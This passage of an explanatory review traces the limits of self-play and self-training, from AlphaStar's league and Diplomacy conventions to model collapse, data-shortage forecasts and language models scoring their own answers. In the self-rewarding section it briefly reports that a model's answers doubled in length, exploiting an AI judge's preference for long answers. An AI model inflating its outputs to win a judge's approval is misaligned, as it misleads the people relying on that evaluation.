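Here f is an ordinary rating, and c is a cyclic part in which each player's wins and losses average out to zero. Suppose A beats B by 5 points, B beats C by 4 and C beats A by 3. If A has a rating of 1 and the others have 0, subtracting the rating differences leaves a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 4. Self-play can make progress by raising f, but new players can also keep beating earlier ones by moving round the cycle.

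Balduzzi and colleagues used Colonel Blotto as one of their test games. Two players each divide 10 coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. A division of 5-5-0 beats 4-3-3, which beats 6-2-2, which beats 5-5-0. The researchers trained populations of strategies, which did better than the final version from self-play given the same amount of training. But much of what self-play had learned was in versions that it would normally discard. When the researchers kept every version and treated them as a population, self-play slightly outperformed two of their three methods in Blotto.

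Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games people enjoy share the shape of a spinning top, where height stands for strength and width for the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest at middling strength and narrows towards perfect play, so a learner that gets strong enough has few cycles left to fall into. This would explain why plain self-play had worked so well in Go.

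Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go as a whole is not transitive, because it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, each player first uses stones on one half of the board to encode a number. Both then look up which number is supposed to win and play accordingly. These strategies are artificial and weak, which fits the idea that most cycles lie well below the top level of play.

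They also sampled about 1,000 programs for each of several games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. Learners that trained against a small population kept cycling among the same programs, while those with a large enough population nearly always reached the strongest one. A learner that starts out stronger, thanks to search or human games, should need fewer opponents. But the sample was mostly general search programs, none of them trained to exploit the strongest ones. KataGo's weakness suggests that cycles are more common among strong programs in full-sized Go than this evidence implied.

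### AlphaStar and its league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each sees only what is near their own units and has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Broadly, an early attack beats a player who invests everything in growth, a solid defence beats the early attack, and growth outpaces the defence.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues expected plain self-play to fail because it could cycle through the same strategies indefinitely and would rarely discover new ones. For example, a program that fights well with ground units will at first do worse if it builds aircraft, because it has not yet learned to use them. To discover that aircraft are worthwhile, it would have to find a precise sequence of thousands of actions by chance.

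DeepMind used human games to deal with the second problem. Its program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games, which by itself put it above 84% of human players. It then improved by playing, but training penalised it for straying far from what the imitation network would do. In some games it also earned a reward for following the opening of a particular human game, so that it kept practising a wide range of strategies.

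The answer to cycling was a *league* of current and past programs with different jobs:

- Main agents try to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league. The other 15% are against old opponents that they have forgotten how to beat and past specialists.
- Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

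The exploiters do not have to be good all-round players. When one finds a winning trick, the main agents train against it until the trick stops working. Exploiters regularly restart from the imitation network, which helps them find different tricks.

When main agents play past members, they meet the hardest ones most often. An opponent's weight in the draw is (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the probability that the agent beats it. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25 and one that it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, so the agent meets the first 25 times as often. It never meets an opponent that it always beats.

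The league trained 12 agents for 44 days and saved almost 900 versions. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official game server. This is good evidence of general strength, but the agents played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not search for a repeatable weakness. Vinyals and colleagues examined the league's agents for one of the game's three playable races and counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

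They also ran smaller experiments to compare ways of choosing opponents. All of these versions started from human games, and none had exploiters. The last column gives the win rate against whichever past version was hardest to beat, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
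| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play achieved almost as high a rating as the best mixture, but the program lost the ability to beat some of its own earlier versions. Playing all past versions equally prevented much of this loss, but progress was slow because the program spent many games on opponents it already beat. Adding main exploiters to the best mixture raised its rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

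Human games made a much bigger difference. Without them, the program reached 149, below the game's built-in "very easy" opponent at 418. Imitation alone reached 936, and imitation followed by learning through play reached 1,020. Adding the penalty for departing from human play raised this to 1,400, and adding the human openings raised it to 1,540.

So changing the opponents largely fixed the cycling, and human data overcame the difficulty of discovering strategies. But the score of 149 is weak evidence of a ceiling, because these experiments used one map and far less training than the full league. The AlphaStar results don't show whether a program could reach the same level in StarCraft without human games.

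### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is about as complex as StarCraft, and OpenAI's program for it, OpenAI Five, learned without recorded human games. Two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes about 20,000 decisions in that time. Each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had their program play 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. They wanted to avoid "strategy collapse", in which a program learns the few tricks that beat its latest opponent and forgets how to counter other strategies. Each past version's score fell when the current program beat it, so the program played more often against versions that were still hard to beat.

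The designers still built in much of their own knowledge. They rewarded the program for collecting gold and destroying buildings as well as for winning, and hand-written scripts chose which items to buy. In a small experiment with rewards only for the final result, the program learned more slowly but eventually beat a scripted opponent consistently.

Berner and colleagues also varied the game itself. For example, a powerful monster called Roshan killed early versions of the program whenever they approached it, so the program could have learned to keep avoiding Roshan even after becoming strong enough to win. The designers therefore randomized Roshan's health in each training game, sometimes setting it so low that weak heroes could kill it. Such changes also gave the program more varied practice, so it is hard to say how much the past opponents contributed to its strength.

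OpenAI Five trained for ten months, and the learning updates alone took about 7 × 10²² operations. In August 2018, it lost both its games at The International, the annual world championship. In April 2019, it beat the reigning champions, OG, two games to none. The game was slightly simplified, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items.

OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and excluding those, it won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 victories against it.

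During the ten months, the designers had changed the game version, the network or its inputs about twenty times, carrying over the trained weights each time. Afterwards, they trained a new network from scratch with the final settings. After two months and a fifth of the computation, it won over 98% of its games against the old one and was still improving when they stopped it. The old network had levelled off at a lower strength, apparently because its weights had been carried through so many changes. Since self-play from a fresh start went well past that level, the plateau was a limit of the old network's training history.

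### Diplomacy and cooperation with people

OpenAI Five's heroes had to cooperate, but only with copies of the same network. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win. Everyone writes their orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. All units are equally strong, so attacks usually need support from other units, including other players' units. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the designer made the game so that nobody can win without help. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

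Self-play can settle on a convention that people don't use. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, they pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, so both conventions are equilibria. Copies of a program that has learned to keep left will always pass one another safely, but they will crash in a country where people drive on the right. Further self-play gives the program no information about which convention people use.

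*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) showed that something like this happens in Diplomacy. Its program, DORA, learned from self-play alone. On each turn, one network proposes promising orders for every player, and another estimates the value of the positions those orders lead to. DORA then searches for an approximate equilibrium among the orders, and both networks learn from the result.

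DORA became superhuman in a two-player version, France against Austria, which has the same map and the same huge choice of orders, so the size of the game was not the obstacle. In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues found that one program trained on human games did extremely badly among six copies of DORA, and that one copy of DORA did poorly among six programs trained on human games.

Starting from human play is not enough to keep a self-play program close to human conventions. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on more than 150,000 human games and then improved it through self-play. It became stronger among other self-play programs but weaker among programs that imitated people, apparently because self-play had moved it away from human conventions.

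The successful repair changed the objective. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, had each player in the search maximise

expected score − λ × (distance from human play)

The distance measures how far the player's move probabilities are from those of a network that imitates people. If τ(a) is the imitation network's probability for an action a, and Q(a) is the action's expected score, the search approaches a strategy with

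probability of a ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, but B scores 0.1 more on average. With λ = 0.1, the program plays B 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 it plays B almost always. The higher λ is, the more closely the program follows human choices, even when another action scores better.

People differ in how closely they follow convention, so the program draws λ from a range of values when it predicts other players' moves. It chooses its own moves with a low λ, so it plays strongly while still predicting that others will play like humans. It uses the same method throughout self-play, so its training partners stay human-like too.

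Bakhtin and colleagues tested the resulting program, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six anonymous humans. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of all participants who played more than two games.

Of the three games, Diplomacy comes closest to showing a limit in principle on self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues write that self-play alone cannot guarantee good results with people, even given infinite computing power and memory. The rules do not determine which of many workable conventions people have adopted, so that information has to come from people. This limit does not apply to two-player contests like StarCraft, where an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent and a suitable form of self-play could find one with enough computation.

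## Training on model-generated text

Language models depend on people for information even more than the Diplomacy programs did. Developers *pretrain* a model by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge collection of mostly human text. Once models began to write part of the web, researchers predicted that models trained on other models' text would get worse, and that progress would stall when developers ran out of human text. The two predictions are linked because model-written text is the obvious substitute for human text, but a poor one if it damages the models trained on it.

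### Why repeated copying loses information

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues began circulating the best-known version of the first prediction in 2023 and published it in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They wrote that indiscriminate training on model output causes "irreversible defects", which they called model collapse. A model first loses the rare cases in the tails of the distribution, and its successors end up producing much the same thing every time.

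The simplest example is a bell curve that learns from its own samples:

1. Draw n samples from a normal distribution with variance σ².
2. Fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes these samples most probable.
3. Throw the old samples away, draw n new ones from the fitted curve, and repeat.

Maximum likelihood estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is on average a little too low:

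expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation. After 100 generations, it is about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰). The tails shrink much faster. In the original distribution, about 1 sample in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the mean. In a distribution with the same mean and 37% of the variance, only about 1 in 2,100 lies above that same point.

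Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. A quantity that either halves or grows by half at each step, with equal probability, shows how both can be true. Its average never changes, but one step of each kind leaves it at 75% of its starting value. Most runs therefore shrink, while a few very large ones keep the average constant.

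The mean also drifts, because each generation's estimate of it is slightly off and later generations don't correct the error. With the unbiased estimate and 100 samples per generation, the mean is typically about one original standard deviation from where it started after 100 generations.

Large datasets slow model collapse. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), a bell curve loses its spread in roughly n generations, where n is the number of samples per generation, and the time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original text. With a million samples per generation instead of 100, a hundred generations would reduce the expected variance by only 0.01%. But a word that appears once in a million words still has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next million, and once it is gone, later generations cannot recover it.

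### Experiments with text and images

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They measured its *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options it has for the next word, so lower is better. Training on a set of Wikipedia articles lowered it from 115 to 34. They then used the model to generate the 64 word pieces following each 64-piece passage, which gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process.

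By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

The decline seems to have levelled off even without the original data. In the graphs from the 2023 version, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Generating the text by searching for the most probable continuations, instead of sampling from all of them, may have contributed to the loss of variety.

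In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained a series of image generators on faces and handwritten digits, with each model after the first trained only on pictures from the one before. When the pictures were sampled without bias, both quality and variety fell, and the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. When sampling was biased towards each model's most typical pictures, the digits stayed realistic but lost variety even faster.

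Alemohammad and colleagues also found that adding the same real pictures to every generation's training data slowed the decline but did not prevent it. When they added enough new real pictures each time, quality and variety held steady. They concluded that without enough fresh real data, future models were "doomed" to lose quality or variety.

### Keeping the original data

In most of the early experiments, researchers discarded the old data after each generation. On the web, old pages mostly stay up when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases by training language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. They had each model write a new collection of the same size, then trained the next model from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far.

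Prediction errors on held-out original stories rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment preserved a fixed set of model-written stories, not human writing.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then explained the difference with a linear model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each generation's model labels the same inputs for the next, with some random noise. If E is the first model's average squared error, the error after n generations is

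- with replacement: E × n
- with accumulation: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds E × π²/6, or about 1.64 E

When each new dataset replaces the previous one, every generation adds the same amount of noise. When the datasets accumulate, the nth is only 1/n of the training data, so its noise shifts the model by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much to the squared error. After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times the original if data is replaced and 1.63 times if it accumulates.

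Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran a control in which the synthetic dataset grew just as fast but they discarded the old data. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so keeping the old data helped beyond making the dataset larger. It helped less in some cases. Image models trained on accumulated faces still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

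This reply answers the prediction of endless decline, but it doesn't show that a model can improve by training on its own text. In the linear model, the first generation is the best. The language models that improved slightly had also trained for more steps than their predecessors, which may explain the gain.

### How much harm a little synthetic data does

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that sounds much worse. They found that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, larger and larger training sets can stop improving a model. Their proof also uses linear models. Suppose the real data follow one set of weights and the synthetic data another, and a share p of the data is synthetic. With unlimited data, the model settles on a mixture of the two, and

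remaining error ≈ p² × (squared difference between the two sets of weights)

More data reduces random noise but not this error, because the synthetic data keep biasing the model towards the wrong weights. When 1% of the data are synthetic, though, the remaining error is one ten-thousandth of what it would be with synthetic data alone, and at 50% it is a quarter. "Strong" collapse in this sense is a plateau that may be very close to perfect performance.

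Dohmatob and colleagues' proof is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues', since an error can stop falling without growing forever. Dohmatob and colleagues count any data as synthetic if it differs statistically from the model's test data, so human text on the wrong subject would have the same effect. Their proof does not consider synthetic data that presents something useful more clearly than ordinary web pages do.

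Such distinctions were missing from much of the public argument. Schaeffer and colleagues quote *Scientific American* as warning that even a little AI-generated text in the training data "eventually becomes poisonous" to a model. They examined 28 research papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, the loss of rare cases, and the appearance of false cases.

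In one experiment with faces, Alemohammad and colleagues found that a measure of the distance between generated and real pictures doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the pictures had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the pictures had stopped getting worse.

Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the accumulation study, gave more weight to experiments that resemble real pretraining, in which old data remain and datasets grow. They forecast that overall error would not rise catastrophically or grow without limit, but that models would lose some rare material. It was unclear how much they would lose or how quickly. In the simplest word-counting model, complete collapse at the scale of the web would take trillions of generations, but rare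 material would disappear long before that.

### A capable model trained on its own text

Keeping enough good data can prevent collapse, but a plateau is still possible. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether self-training could improve larger models than those in the earlier text experiments. They used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open language model. In each of three rounds, each model generated a billion tokens (word pieces) and then continued its pretraining on them. It wrote each text either without a prompt or as a continuation of the first 3 or 64 tokens of an original document.

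| Model | Average score on six tests at the start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 59.9 | 58.4 to 59.0 |
| 13 billion parameters | 65.3 | 63.1 to 63.6 |

The average never rose above its starting value in any round. For the smaller model, the researchers also tried ranking the texts by how predictable they were to the model and keeping only the top, middle or bottom third. The best of these filters left the average unchanged.

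To check that the training settings were not to blame, the researchers trained the same models on a billion tokens from OLMo-2's later training data. This raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 but left the larger model's at 65.3. Self-written text did some harm, lowering the larger model's score to 64.5 after one round. But the larger model's failure to improve is weak evidence against synthetic text in particular, because the developers' data did not improve it either.

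Nakamura and colleagues concluded that the self-improvement reported in other studies probably comes from "human-designed, strategic synthetic pipelines that inject external intelligence", such as carefully written prompts and quality filters. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test such a pipeline. The method in *Continually self-improving AI* for writing new documents from old ones fits their account because people designed it, although no stronger model supplied the text.

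### When human text might run out

The research group Epoch AI made the most detailed forecasts of a data shortage. In November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted in *Will we run out of ML data?* that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, with a median date in 2024, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They did not predict that progress would then stop, and put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040 at about 20%. Their forecasts assumed that existing trends would continue without major gains in data efficiency, an assumption they called unrealistic. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that scaling could stagnate for lack of data.

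The predicted date for running out of high-quality text soon moved. In the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that the web indexed by search engines holds about 510 trillion tokens, or word pieces. They judged 10% to 40% of web text good enough to use once duplicates were removed, and allowed for training on the same text several times. Epoch AI's summary of the revision, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, puts the effective supply at about 300 trillion tokens.

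The largest training sets of 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a set of 10 trillion tokens would reach about 330 trillion in four years, around the new median date of 2028. Epoch AI gave an 80% chance that developers would use up the supply between 2026 and 2032.

The date depends on how developers train. Many *overtrain*, which means training a smaller model on more text than would give the best performance for the computing power used, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimated that the supply would last until 2027 if developers used five times the usual amount of text per parameter, but only until 2025 if they used a hundred times.

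Two findings moved the predicted shortage of text later than 2024. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models better than collections of books and papers, which increased the estimated supply fivefold. Models could also train on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. The 2024 date had therefore depended on assumptions about how text would be chosen and used.

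In December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever made a similar prediction at the NeurIPS conference. He said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" because computing power was growing while "we have but one internet" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, Reuters). He also compared data to fossil fuel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*.

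Sutskever limited his claim to one training method, although people often cite the talk as a forecast of a general plateau. He also predicted superintelligent machines and suggested that AI could generate new data itself. A year later, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

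### Synthetic text in practice

By the time of Sutskever's talk, developers were already pretraining models on large amounts of synthetic text. Microsoft released Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, that month. According to its technical report, synthetic text made up 40% of its training mixture, and web text rewritten by a model made up another 15%. Much of the synthetic text came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Phi-4 nevertheless beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions, by 56% to 51%, and on competition mathematics, by 80% to 75%.

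A model can therefore outperform its teacher on some tasks, but not on all of them. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Phi-4 answered only 3% correctly, while its teacher, GPT-4o, answered 39%. This fits the difference between reasoning from known facts and learning new ones. Exercises with worked solutions can make reasoning easier to learn, but they do not teach a small model thousands of obscure names and dates. Because Phi-4 had a much larger teacher, it is not an example of a model improving by training on its own text.

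Rewriting web pages keeps more of the original information. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite noisy web pages in other styles, such as an encyclopedia article or questions and answers. Training on the rewritten and original pages together was about three times as fast as training on the originals alone.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to measure the effect of the share of synthetic text in the training data. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on newly generated textbooks gave notably worse results on many subjects. The best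 share of rephrased text was usually around 30%.

These results contradict the claim that any synthetic text harms a model, but they support the warning against training on synthetic text alone. They cover only one round of training, so they cannot show whether the benefit would last if each new model rewrote the text used to train the next. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a strong model usually generates text for a smaller one, which leaves open what should generate text for the strongest model.

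The developers of the strongest models publish too little to show how much model-generated text they train on. Villalobos and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their dataset figures because OpenAI and Google had not reported the sizes. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) likewise lists training sources only for models whose developers state them. Some synthetic material also enters training data unintentionally. Alemohammad and colleagues found AI-generated pictures in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

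Leading models have kept improving since 2024, so the expected shortage of high-quality text did not stop progress. The revised median date of 2028 is still to come. The improvement does not by itself show that synthetic text can replace human text in pretraining, because developers also began to train models heavily on problems with checkable answers, which needs far less human writing. Villalobos and colleagues expect models will eventually have to learn from experiments and other contact with the world to know more about it than people do.

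## Language models that judge their own answers

When OLMo-2 trained on its own unselected text, its scores fell slightly. A model might do better if it trained only on its best outputs, but without an answer key, a test program or a human rater, it has to choose them itself. Predictions of a plateau have been more accurate for this kind of training loop than for any other.

### Self-distillation

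In the simplest loop, each model learns from the previous model's outputs without any selection among them. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained an image classifier, then trained a new network of the same design to reproduce its outputs, and repeated the process. The new networks usually made fewer errors than the first. One likely reason is that a classifier outputs probabilities, and "80% cat, 15% lynx, 5% dog" gives the next network more information than the label "cat" alone. The gains were uneven and stopped after a few generations.

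In *Self-Training with Noisy Student Improves ImageNet Classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2020) got better results from the idea by making the copying harder. A teacher network labelled 300 million photographs. A student network at least as large then had to match those labels when given distorted versions of the photographs, with parts of the student randomly switched off. The student then became the next teacher. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, accuracy was 87.6% after one round, 88.1% after two and 88.4% after three, compared with 85.5% for the same network with ordinary training. The photographs were real and every student also trained on ImageNet's human labels, so this was not a closed loop.

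Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) worked out what happens when each learner sees only its predecessor's outputs, in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*. Their learner builds its predictions from a fixed set of patterns, some broad and some finely detailed, and pays a penalty for complicated solutions. Each round multiplies the contribution of pattern j by

d_j / (d_j + c)

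where d_j is large for patterns that the learner picks up easily, and c reflects the strength of the penalty. In the proof c changes from round to round, but suppose it stays at 1. A pattern with d = 9 keeps 90% of its contribution in each round, and one with d = 1 keeps 50%. After five rounds, they have 59% and 3% left. If the detailed pattern is mostly noise, the early rounds help, because they remove it much faster than the broad one. Later rounds wear away the broad pattern as well, and the predictions eventually shrink to nothing.

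Borup and Andersen (2021) showed in *Even Your Teacher Needs Training* that mixing the original labels back in prevents this. If the labels get half the weight in every round, the two patterns in the example settle at about 82% and 33%. Both proofs assume fixed patterns, so they only suggest what a neural network will do. But they are consistent with the experiments on model collapse, where keeping the original data also stopped the decline.

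### Letting the model choose

The usual way to choose among a language model's answers is a majority vote. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Jiaxin Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had Google's PaLM model attempt each training question 32 times. They kept the reasoning that led to the most common answer and trained PaLM on it, without using the correct answers. Before this training, a single attempt at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was right 56.5% of the time, and a vote was right 74.4% of the time. After training, a single attempt was right 73.5% of the time, nearly matching the earlier vote, and a new vote reached 82.1%.

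To see how this works, suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The chance that at least three of five independent attempts are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

so the vote raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 32%. The vote favours whichever answer is more common, right or wrong.

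Suppose training makes a single attempt exactly as accurate as the vote, and the model starts with 60% accuracy on two-thirds of the questions and 40% on the rest.

| Rounds of training | Average accuracy | Chance that at least one of five attempts is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 97% |
| 1 | 56% | 95% |
| 2 | 60% | 88% |
| 3 | 65% | 74% |
| 4 | 67% | 67% |

Accuracy stops rising at 67%, the share of questions on which the most common answer was initially right. By then every attempt at a question gives the same answer, so another vote changes nothing. The last column falls because the model no longer produces the right answers that used to be in the minority. Real training follows this pattern less exactly, since practice on one question also changes the answers to others.

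Voting requires answers that can be counted, which rules out tasks such as writing a letter. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 score its own answers instead. The model wrote new requests, answered each one four times and scored every answer out of five using a written rubric. Training then raised the probability of the highest-scoring answer relative to the lowest-scoring one. The improved model did both the writing and the scoring in the next round.

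Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, trains a model without scoring its answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. For each request, the method pairs a reference answer with one the model has just written, then trains the model to make the reference more probable relative to its own answer. Despite its name, SPIN uses outside information, because the reference answers come from people or from another model. Chen and colleagues took theirs from conversations that ChatGPT generated.

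Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that SPIN is a form of imitation. If πₖ(y) is the model's probability for answer y after k rounds, and π*(y) is the probability that the writer of the references gives that answer, an ideal round produces

πₖ₊₁(y) ∝ πₖ(y) × (π*(y) / πₖ(y))^(1/β)

where β controls how far the model moves in one round. Suppose that β is 2, and that the reference writer chooses answer A over answer B 90% of the time, while the model does so 10% of the time. The model's figure then goes to 50%, 75%, 84% and 87% in successive rounds. It approaches 90% and never passes it. When the model's answers look just like the references, training has nothing left to work on.

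### Sharpening and the generation–verification gap

Audrey Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) called the general process *sharpening* in *Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism*. It shifts probability towards the outputs that the model already rates highest. The gain is in computation, because training lets the model produce good answers immediately instead of finding them slowly through a search or a vote, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to reproduce the results of its search.

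How well sharpening works depends on *coverage*, which is how often the model already produces its best answer. Training can easily find and reinforce an answer that appears once in 20 attempts, but it is very unlikely to find one that appears once in a million. Huang and colleagues proved that, with good coverage, training on the best of many samples is close to the most efficient method possible. They also found that reinforcement learning can sometimes work with less coverage if it deliberately explores.

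Sharpening improves a model only if the outputs it rates highly are better. Song and colleagues measured this with the generation–verification gap, which varied a good deal between tasks. They found almost no gap on factual questions. Checking who wrote a novel takes the same knowledge as answering the question, so a model that lacks that knowledge can't check its own answer either. Checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one, but only the largest models they tested could do it well enough to benefit.

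On tasks where there was a gap, it tended to grow with the computing power used in pretraining. But it disappeared within two or three rounds, as fast in larger models as in small ones. The chance of at least one right answer in many attempts also fell, as in the table above. A better pretrained model therefore gets a larger one-off gain from judging itself, but the loop still does not sustain itself.

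### Where the loops stopped

Language models can misjudge their own answers even before they are trained on those judgments. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers and fix any mistakes. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a test of common sense, because it abandoned many correct answers when asked to look for problems. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but some of them had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on the mathematics problems. Later models learned to catch many of their own mistakes, largely through training on problems with checkable answers.

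Yuan and colleagues ran their self-rewarding loop for three rounds. The share of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to those of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing more often with human rankings. Its scores were still rising when they stopped, so the result provides little evidence about a plateau. But its answers had more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to favour long answers, so part of the improvement may not be real.

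SPIN's gains shrank over successive rounds, much as the imitation account predicts. Over four rounds, Chen and colleagues' model gained 2.7, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.2 points on an average of six tests. Li and colleagues ran their own variant for six rounds on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its average on four tests rose from 63.2 to 65.6, 66.3 and 66.7 in the first three rounds, then stayed about level for the last three.

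Their comparison also leaves it unclear how much the self-play contributed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same reference answers brought Qwen3-4B to an average of 64.9, and three rounds of the original SPIN brought it to 64.8. SPIN did slightly better on school mathematics, with 86.3% against 85.7%. Li and colleagues point out that some reference answers are no better than the model's own, which makes the training signal ambiguous or wrong in those cases. This may explain the small difference. Better reference answers would raise the limit on SPIN's performance, but someone would have to supply them.

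Gains can level off or reverse even when a model's answers are checked against an answer key. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) trained three open models for up to five rounds on mathematics, coding and common-sense questions. In each round the model attempted every problem 50 times, and the researchers used the answer key to identify the correct attempts. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained 12 points on GSM8K, a mathematics test, reaching 53.9%, but only about 2 points on coding problems. Across models and tests, the gains tended to level off or reverse slightly after four or five rounds.

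Meanwhile, the models' solutions became less varied, and they did worse on kinds of problem they had not trained on. Wu and colleagues call this *self-improvement reversal*. Checking each answer correctly does not preserve unusual solutions, and the set of problems stayed the same. They also found that models that already solved many of the test problems after an initial round of ordinary training gained more from learning to prefer right answers over wrong ones, while weaker models did better by simply training on their right answers. This fits the idea that what sharpening can achieve depends on coverage.

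### "ChatGPT-Zero"

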